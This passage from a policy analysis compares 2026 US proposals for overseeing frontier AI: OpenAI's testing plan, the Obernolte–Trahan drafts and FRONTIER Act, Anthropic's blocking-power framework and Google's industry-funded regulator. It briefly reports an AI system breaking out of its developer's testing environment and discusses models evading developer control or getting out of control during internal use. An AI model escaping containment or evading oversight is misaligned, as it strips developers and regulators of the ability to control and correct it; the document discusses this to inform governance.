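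Silence about the centre's findings would particularly damage OpenAI's plan, because a government that can't stop a release can influence it only by telling the developer and the public what its testers found. The plan would require the developer to publish the findings, which helps if the White House wants to suppress them, but not if officials have rewritten them before the developer sees them. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to send its findings to the developer and Congress on the same day, with a public version soon after.

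Political control would be even more dangerous under pre-release approval, because a White House that could influence the testers could hold back a critic's model and approve a friend's. Anyone who expects officials to abuse their power therefore has reason to prefer testing without a veto, but also to insist on independent testers.

### Whether capacity has to come first

Chris Lehane argued that any decision on approval should wait because the government has to build its testing capacity first. Pre-release approval and government testing need many of the same people. If the hypothetical company gave CAISI its model, hacking specialists would have to run the same attacks, with the safeguards off and then on, whether or not the government could block the release. An approval office would also need a written standard for how much help with hacking is too much, lawyers to defend its decisions,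 and someone to hear appeals.

Approval agencies don't always do their own testing, though. The Food and Drug Administration mostly reviews trials that drug companies run and pay for. An AI approval office could likewise set the tests and check the developer's results, which would take fewer government testers. The government would still need enough skilled testers to repeat the most important tests itself, because a careless test for a dangerous ability such as hacking will often miss it, which helps the developer. Drug companies have more reason to test carefully, since a careless trial will often fail to show that their drug works.

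The government could also regulate AI in a similar way to cars. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with the government's crash tests, whose results help the public compare cars and help officials write safety standards. American carmakers certify their own cars without waiting for federal approval, but the government can order a recall. A similar system for AI would combine public testing with the power to block models. It would need fewer officials than approving every frontier model, because they would prepare legal cases only against the few that looked dangerous. But recalls work less well for AI, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

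Under OpenAI's plan, some models could be released without a government check if CAISI had too few testers. If models needed approval before release, developers would lose sales because of the same shortage, so AI companies would have a stronger reason to lobby for a well-staffed CAISI.

That happened with drugs. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over new drugs decades before the agency had enough reviewers to use it quickly. After years of complaints about delays, a 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. A similar fee could pay for AI testing. Spread over 24 models, $100 million is about $4.2 million each, which the hypothetical company earns in less than eight hours. Fees can make an agency too anxious to please the companies it charges, so Congress would have to set the fees in law and keep them independent of the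 test results.

The drug precedent also shows the risk of delay, because patients waited while the agency caught up. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a long wait for approval could take up most of its commercial life. If CAISI had to approve every frontier model with its 2026 budget, the delays would probably be severe, and Lehane is right to want more testers before anyone imposes that requirement. His argument is much weaker against giving CAISI a narrow power to block releases, limited to the few models it had managed to test properly.

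Waiting for capacity also assumes that Congress will pay for it. Kratsios, Obernolte, Lofgren and OpenAI all said in the summer of 2026 that CAISI should have more money, but in November it was still getting $10 million a year.

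## The Obernolte–Trahan bills: audits, a federal testing body and limits on state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a way to check frontier developers without first hiring hundreds of government testers. The largest developers would pay private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department to examine their safety practices. In exchange, Congress would limit what states could demand of those developers. The limits on states caused most of the trouble, and the proposal went through three versions in six months.

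| Version | Who checks the developer | Federal power over a dangerous model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4 | Licensed private auditors | No power to stop it | No state rules on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Private auditors, with licensed ones for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary can suspend it | No state rules in three areas of frontier safety, with no end date |
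| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Licensed private organisations | Government can block it | Stronger state laws survive |

### The June draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal preemption of state AI laws. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the bill. The two published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft two days after Trump signed his executive order. Obernolte's office announced that two more members from each party had joined them. Most of the draft's 45 sections covered matters that had little to do with frontier models, such as AI lessons in schools, labour statistics and research alliances with other countries.

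The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the frontier provisions with state laws. The provisions would have applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have had to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards. They would also have had to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

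Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. Every six months they would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, to check whether they were obeying the law and whether their safeguards were adequate. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

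Much of this came from the states. Bullock found that the draft copied some provisions almost word for word from California's S.B. 53. The main addition was a licensing system for auditors. Illinois also planned to require audits, but its law let developers choose and pay their auditors under vague standards. Bullock expected those auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The draft would let CAISI set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's licence. It would also make CAISI a separate agency outside NIST, with a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year.

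*A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The draft included a federal testing programme, but developers could choose whether to use it. The hypothetical developer would have had to publish a report on its model's risks and hire an auditor, but it could still have released the model without government approval or testing.

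Bullock also pointed out that CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but that it wasn't clear whether the developer had to do anything if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. He said Trahan's office had signalled it might fix this.

### The fight over state laws

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws would still have applied to developers. The ban was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Obernolte had supported in 2025. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

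Accounts differed on which state laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office named California's A.B. 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of S.B. 942, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", meaning that federal rules would take over their subject. But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override Illinois's new law.

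The Washington Examiner was probably wrong about Illinois. The draft's definition of "development" included deciding before release whether a model met safety thresholds, which is a central subject of the state frontier AI laws. FPF expected the draft to affect those laws most.

Bullock thought courts would go further and consider what a state law did in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only federal law could do. Similarly, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock was more worried about laws that states hadn't passed yet, because the draft would have blocked them through 2029 while the models grew more dangerous. He called the draft the best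 federal framework anyone had proposed but "net-negative as written". He thought most AI safety advocates would have supported the bill or stayed neutral if the sponsors had limited preemption to the state requirements that the federal rules replaced.

The House never voted on the draft, so the evidence of how it divided members comes from their statements. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. The House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", which suggests that it also found the federal rules too weak. Bullock replied that the other bills in Congress were weaker, with a few exceptions such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

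Republicans were split over preemption as well. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Trump had demanded "one Federal Standard" the previous November, then issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, 2026). Obernolte had therefore accepted less preemption than he and Trump wanted, but some Republicans still thought it was too much. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that no preemption law could pass without a bipartisan compromise.

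More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption clause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the provision for independent auditors but wanted the states to keep leading on AI protections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry.

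NetChoice, a technology industry group, feared that audits would expose trade secrets. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules would be "just words on paper". But the most common objection, raised by both parties, was to the preemption of state law. Pre-release approval hardly came up, since the draft didn't propose it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

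Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its number is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors left out the draft's sections on schools and jobs and its whistleblower protections.

The bill divides developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. These duties apply regardless of revenue. Under the draft, a company funded by investors could have trained a frontier model without having any of these duties until it had $50 million in sales.

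A developer is "large" if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. A developer is "very large" if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only its own staff use.

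The hypothetical company earns $5 billion a year, so it would almost certainly meet the higher revenue test. Its spending would then determine whether it counted as very large. If it had spent only $8 billion, an auditor would check that it followed its own rules, but no licensed organisation would have to judge whether those rules were any good.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but criticises these thresholds. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still not count as very large, so he would let a company qualify by meeting either threshold. He also objects that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it as training became more efficient.

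#### The standard the verifiers apply

Verification organisations would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is an unusual test for a safety auditor. An engineer can check whether a filter blocks requests for help with a weapon, but weighing a small chance of mass deaths against faster medical research takes political as well as technical judgement. A developer could also defend weaker safeguards by promising larger benefits.

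The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or planned to respond. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that was adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to answer or for lying in the report to the government, but not for honestly refusing to make the changes, so Bullock's objection to the June draft still partly applies. The Commerce Department could write rules on when corrections become mandatory, but the bill doesn't make clear what the penalty would be for breaking those rules.

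The safety frameworks have more legal force. A large developer must "comply with" its published framework and can be fined up to $1 million a day if it doesn't. If its framework ruled out releasing a model that gives serious help with hacking, releasing such a model would break federal law. But the developer could rewrite the framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days afterwards.

A large developer would also have to file a yearly ownership statement and pay a fee before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the bill gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting the statement. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, which equals about one minute of the hypothetical company's revenue.

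#### Who watches the verifiers

King expects competition to improve the verifiers, because no developer would want one that was slow or incompetent. But a developer might well want a lenient one, as Bullock had warned about Illinois. The bill's main safeguard against leniency is that the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

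The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. That may persuade more organisations to do the work, but it removes another reason for them to be careful and leaves it almost entirely to the Commerce Department to discipline them. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security to issue the licences. The bill authorises no funding for the office.

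Verification would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it issued the first suitable licence, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a licensed verifier. If the department never issued one, the hiring requirement would never take effect.

The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role and doesn't require government officials to test any model. King thinks CAISI should get more money and supply the testing methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

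### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The June draft lacked this power.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model provides help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

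The bill defines "imminent" loosely, requiring the risk to be present or impending but not the disaster itself. A model that could help someone shut down a power grid next year arguably presents that risk today. A Secretary who wanted to act early could argue that the definition allows it, though a court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

The order could be narrower than a ban. If the hypothetical company's model gave dangerous help with hacking, the Secretary could allow only security firms to use it, or allow a general release only with certain safeguards. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by making a small change and releasing the model under another name.

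#### From first order to court

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The table shows the longest timetable for the hypothetical company if it waited until the last day to ask for a hearing.

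| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's decision on the hearing is due |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

To issue a final order, the Secretary would need to make a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary had published testing methods relevant to the danger, the finding would have to include a technical assessment that used them. Each 90-day renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. The developer could ask for the order to be lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

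If the Secretary missed the deadline for deciding on the hearing, the developer would benefit. The Secretary couldn't issue a final order without that decision, so the provisional order would lapse on day 45. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts.

The protections are weaker during those first 45 days. The hearing officer would work for the Secretary who issued the order, although the Secretary would have to share the evidence and prove it was adequate. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so a Secretary could stop a release for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it against any other claim. The bill requires notice to Congress within three days but doesn't require publication of provisional orders, so the public might not learn why a model was delayed.

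Once an order was final, the company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary", but not merely because the judge disagreed about the danger. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

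#### An exclusive power

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If one tried, the developer could sue. This restriction looks like a response to June's export controls on Fable 5, which Bullock had called a heavy-handed and possibly unlawful improvisation that gave Anthropic no due process.

But officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction. An export restriction based on foreign access to American technology, or on a security risk too small to count as catastrophic, would probably still be lawful. The clause would work best against an official who openly used another law to address the danger section 8 covers.

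#### How the Secretary would find out

A blocking power is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. A verification organisation would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary if a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers could also receive an emergency order, but no verification organisation would monitor them for the government. These developers' reports would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no explicit duty to pass on a warning.

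The hypothetical company could also publish its risk report on the day it released the model. If the company wasn't large enough to need a verifier, the Secretary might first learn of the model's hacking abilities from that report. The Secretary could then stop the company from offering the model, but that would be too late if the company had already published the weights.

### Narrower preemption with no end date

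The July bill replaced the ban on state laws about AI development with limits on state rules about catastrophic risk, covering what developers must disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they must report. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, decide which systems their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit would take precedence over theirs.

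This addressed much of the criticism that the June draft would displace unrelated laws. But the sponsors dropped the three-year limit, so the new restrictions would last until Congress changed them. The second area includes any state requirement that a developer obtain "approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk, so California couldn't create its own version of the approval system that Altman had asked Congress to reject.

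The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the bill would displace existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. "Enforce" suggests that the bill would displace existing laws, while "new" could mean that it affects only later ones, which is how King describes it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute evidently thought existing laws were at risk, because it asked Congress not to displace them until the federal replacements were ready. The bill has no such delay, although its safety frameworks and yearly audits wouldn't become mandatory until a year after enactment.

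Bullock much preferred this version, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, along with praise from groups across the political spectrum. Sponsors tend to select the most favorable reactions, but several of these also asked for changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gave the bill a similarly mixed review.

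King defended the narrower preemption because conflicting state rules could force companies to build separate products for different states. He also praised the sponsors for leaving detailed safety standards out of the law, because they would soon be out of date. His colleague Samuel Hammond called the bill "light-touch". The bill would let an official shut down a company's main product, which would be a heavy burden for that company, but most developers would never receive such an order.

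The sponsors presented the bill as a response to a growing danger. In a statement that Jay Obernolte's office published on July 23, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass before this Congress ended.

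### How the bill lost its Republican sponsor

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill in October.

Many Democrats still considered it unacceptable because of preemption, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, two House Democrats who were preparing their own bill, both said they disliked it for that reason. Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to force through a bill of their choosing after the November elections, so they began to offer alternatives.

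The narrower preemption clause had won over policy experts such as Bullock, but not these Democrats. By early December Trahan had revised the bill again so that federal requirements would be a minimum and would no longer override stronger state laws. This reversed the arrangement that Haworth had attacked in June.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI proposals then before Congress. The bill would let the government block dangerous models but would not require approval before release. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers instead of direct government testing.

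Without binding standards, verifiers and officials would have more freedom to adapt as models changed. But developers would have less warning of what might lead to a blocking order, and two verifiers could reach different conclusions about similar models. The government would find it easier to defend an order in court if the developer had broken a published rule.

Trahan may also have lost her Republican partner because of the revision. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by December 4, although she said the two were still talking. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, so a bill that let states impose stronger rules offered him much less. Trahan had more reason to satisfy her party, which was due to take control of Congress in January. But a Democratic majority would still need some Republican votes to pass a law. Adam Thierer of the R Street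 Institute had said in October, in response to a Senate Democrat's plan, that there would be no compromise without preemption of state laws on frontier models.

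## Anthropic's proposal for a blocking power, and where the other developers stood

Anthropic asked for a power to block unsafe models six weeks before the FRONTIER Act proposed letting the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous ones. The company published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, a week after Altman's visit to Washington. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a frontier model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards.

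Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as the essay, said this power went beyond current law and any proposal then in Congress. That was fair, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would keep a model off the market if its developer refused to cooperate with testers, but not because of what they found.

### Why Anthropic wanted more than disclosure

Until 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make developers publish their safety practices, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that with a fixed list of requirements, minor items could take up 95 percent of the compliance work while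 some of the biggest risks weren't on the list.

Mythos Preview's hacking abilities convinced him that the risks were now definite enough for binding rules. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. He also thought the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear materials than aircraft and need stricter control than he was proposing. He didn't want Congress to legislate for that yet.

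His experience with the safety policy is also a warning about requiring approval. An approval office needs a standard that models must pass, and one written into law is harder to correct than a company policy. Anthropic's framework relies on evaluators to judge how much risk remains once a model's safeguards are working, rather than setting a pass mark. This is more flexible but gives developers less warning of what will count as too dangerous.

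### What developers would have to do

Anthropic's proposed rules would cover developers above 10^25 FLOP that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies that would qualify, with Meta as a possible fifth. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

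These developers would test their models for the framework's four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and publish the results in system cards and risk reports. A system card would accompany each general release of a model that is materially more capable, or less well protected, than its predecessors. A risk report, due at least every six months, would cover all the models a company offers to customers and any much riskier ones it uses internally. The developers would have to publish most of their reasoning, so that an outsider could reach roughly the same conclusion about the danger as someone with access to everything.

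Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it.

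The framework doesn't require an outsider to examine a model before its release. The evaluator publishes its review after each six-monthly risk report, so a model released the day after one report could be on sale for half a year before the next review. Amodei's essay gives a different impression, because it calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party and a power to block releases based on the results. To block a dangerous model before anyone could use it, Congress would have to add a deadline for outside testing.

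### The four violations

The framework offers lawmakers several enforcement options. In all of them, the agency reads the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews to check for any of four violations, each of which the hypothetical company from the first section could commit.

| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| A required report or evaluation is missing | The company releases its model without a system card |
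| The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough | The company hires a firm that owns its shares |
| The evaluator lacked time or access | The company gives the evaluator two days with the model |
| An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards | The evaluator finds that criminals could easily get past the filters and use the model to attack power grids |

Only the last violation depends on how dangerous the model is. Either the developer, in its own risk assessment, or the evaluator can make that finding. A developer that had found its model catastrophically dangerous would be unlikely to have released it, so in practice the evaluator's opinion would matter most.

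The agency could seek a fine for releasing a model with inadequate protection, a ban on releasing further covered models until the company corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on access to a model already in use. Anthropic also proposes fines for failing to evaluate models, publish a safety framework or report incidents. These fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic suggests no percentage. At 1 percent of yearly revenue, the hypothetical company would pay $50 million.

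The bar on further releases is an unusual penalty because it mainly affects the company's next model. Customers could keep using the current model even if it turned out to be dangerous, unless the case was extreme enough to justify restrictions. But frontier developers depend on frequent releases, so even a few months without a new model could cost them far more than a fine.

### Limits on the agency's power

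Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent officials from abusing these powers. The law could require the agency to sue, so that only a court could impose a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could speed up the lawsuit or let the agency issue a provisional order that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. The law could also forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, confining it to the four violations. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge a remedy through fast judicial review.

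Lawmakers could combine the remedies and safeguards as they liked, with very different results. The hypothetical company could keep selling its model during the case if the agency had to win a lawsuit first, but it would have to stop selling and then go to court if the agency could issue an order directly. Anthropic doesn't choose between these options, but suggests that Congress could start with a lighter version and revisit the choice as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced.

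Suppose Congress adopted all the safeguards, and the hypothetical company released its model with a system card that admitted the model could hack but argued that filters made it safe. Government experts who disagreed couldn't act on their own conclusion and would have to wait for the evaluator's. The agency could sue if the evaluator also found the filters inadequate. If the evaluator agreed with the company, the agency would have no case unless it could show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, was rushed or was denied access.

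That last possibility weakens the limit on official discretion. An agency that isn't allowed to judge the model could still judge the evaluator, whose qualifications Anthropic would let it assess case by case. Officials who wanted to stop a release could look for faults in the evaluation. Licensing evaluators in advance, which Anthropic also suggests, would make this harder.

OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer release its model if testing is late. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer is in violation if an evaluation isn't complete when it is due, even if the evaluator caused the delay. This would give developers a strong reason to hire evaluators early and give them what they need, but a shortage of evaluators could put even a cooperative developer in violation.

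#### A real block, two days later

The June 12 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned foreign access, but they led Anthropic to withdraw Fable at home as well as abroad. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that officials had turned to export controls after Anthropic refused their request to take Fable off the market. Fable returned in early July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

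Under Anthropic's framework, the government would have needed one of the four violations and, in some versions, a court's agreement to block a model. The government would also have had to apply the same standard to OpenAI. Anthropic would have had much better protection than it got in June.

But the case also shows a weakness in the framework. Smith thought the government was right to act because it had information pointing to an urgent cybersecurity risk. If Congress adopted the rule against officials acting on their own view of the risk, such information wouldn't be enough. The agency would have to persuade an evaluator or find a fault in the paperwork while the danger continued. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because the Commerce Secretary can issue a temporary order on a preliminary finding and must justify it soon afterwards. Anthropic's provisional remedies would speed up enforcement,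 but they may still require a violation.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Amodei wanted Congress to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Humans First letter had cited aviation in May as a precedent for government approval, and some readers thought Amodei meant much the same. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarized his essay as proposing that models, like aircraft, would have to pass technical inspections "before they ship".

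A new aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves its design, but Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model unless the agency overseeing AI intervened. FAA officials can also refuse a certificate because they judge that a design fails their safety standards, whereas one of Anthropic's main safeguards would stop the AI agency from relying on its own judgement of the danger.

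The comparison works better after release. The FAA can ground an aircraft it has already certified, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months after two fatal crashes. The agency Anthropic proposed could similarly seek limits on a model already in use, though those limits would do little once people had downloaded the weights.

Both systems also rely on people outside the government for technical work. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on its behalf, which drew heavy criticism after the 737 MAX crashes. Anthropic's independence rules are stricter because they would exclude anyone with a financial interest in the developer. Amodei would also accept a government agency as the evaluator. That would bring the system closer to the FAA's, but it would undo the rule against officials acting on their own view of the risk, because officials would make the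 finding that triggered a penalty.

Amodei also compared AI to cars and drugs. His proposal most closely resembles car regulation, because the government can recall cars but doesn't approve them before sale. Calling the framework "a recall power for AI" would have been more accurate than comparing it to the FAA, though it would have sounded less reassuring.

### Whether strict rules protect the largest companies

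Axios predicted on the day of publication that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had opposed the June executive order, made that accusation in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks believed Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow.

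Amodei addressed the charge in a post on X responding to comments by the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He argued that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules are. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that it wants to leave room for models with downloadable weights. In the argument that followed, Sacks called any AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for testing and approval that would handicap American companies against Chinese ones.

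The thresholds support Amodei, because a start-up below both financial limits would have no duties under the framework, however large its model. But the limits that protect small companies also somewhat reduce safety. If the hypothetical company earned only $400 million a year and spent $900 million on research, it could release the same model with the same hacking abilities and still be exempt.

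Companies just above the limits have a stronger objection. A developer spending slightly more than $1 billion on research would face the same reporting and evaluation duties as Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. Reports and an evaluator would still cost little compared with a billion-dollar research budget. A mistaken bar on new releases would do more harm, because a smaller company would have fewer other products to bring in revenue.

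Sacks's complaint about queues doesn't apply to the framework, since no model would have to wait for approval. Kahn answered more generally that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains find easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison doesn't show that frontier AI would stay competitive. Amodei accepted that the cost of computing already concentrates the industry. The rules would add to that concentration, probably slightly.

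Anthropic had commercial reasons to influence the debate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. Amodei also wrote that the company intended to put substantial money behind its proposals. These are reasons to check the framework carefully, but it gives Anthropic no obvious advantage over OpenAI or Google, which would face the same rules.

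### Who would do the evaluating

The framework depends on evaluators, but Anthropic admits that a mature supply of them doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's blueprint for the same problem.

Part of Anthropic's answer is to create a market for evaluators. It proposes standards and possibly licences for them, government or pooled industry funding so that evaluators don't depend on one client, and cooling-off periods before they can work for a developer. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment would do the most to protect evaluators' independence, because a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by hiring another.

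Five developers reporting twice a year would need ten reviews a year, which is far more manageable than covering the whole industry. The six-month start is a harder problem, since the FRONTIER Act would allow about that long just for writing the licensing rules. If Anthropic's deadline came before the standards were set, a company couldn't be sure that its evaluator would count as qualified, and using an unqualified one would be a violation.

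### Models that a company uses only internally

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the blocking power might not cover models that a developer uses only internally. A company might use its most dangerous model to write code and run experiments without ever selling it, and if that model got out of control, it could do serious damage before any customer saw it. Automated research, one of the four risks in the framework, happens mostly inside AI companies.

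Anthropic's text covers some of this. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its release, and the risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. But the violation based on danger applies to models "as deployed", and the framework doesn't define deployment. Elsewhere it mentions models that a developer "deploys internally", which suggests that the word could cover internal use. The essay and the company's summary mostly discuss releases, though, so a court might accept either reading.

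Even on the broader reading, the first public account of an internal model could be a risk report published nearly six months after the company began using it, because a system card is due only when a developer offers a model for general access. By then the model might have helped to build its successor. Congress could resolve the legal uncertainty by defining deployment to include internal use, as the FRONTIER Act does for its suspension power. It could also shorten the delay by requiring a report before a developer uses a much more capable model for research.

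By December Amodei was proposing a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, along with audits and evaluators based inside the companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. The pause would give evaluators time to examine an internal model before it sped up research, though the company could presumably still use it for other work. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

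### Google: an industry-funded regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a private regulator, called a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. It is modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than an ordinary agency.

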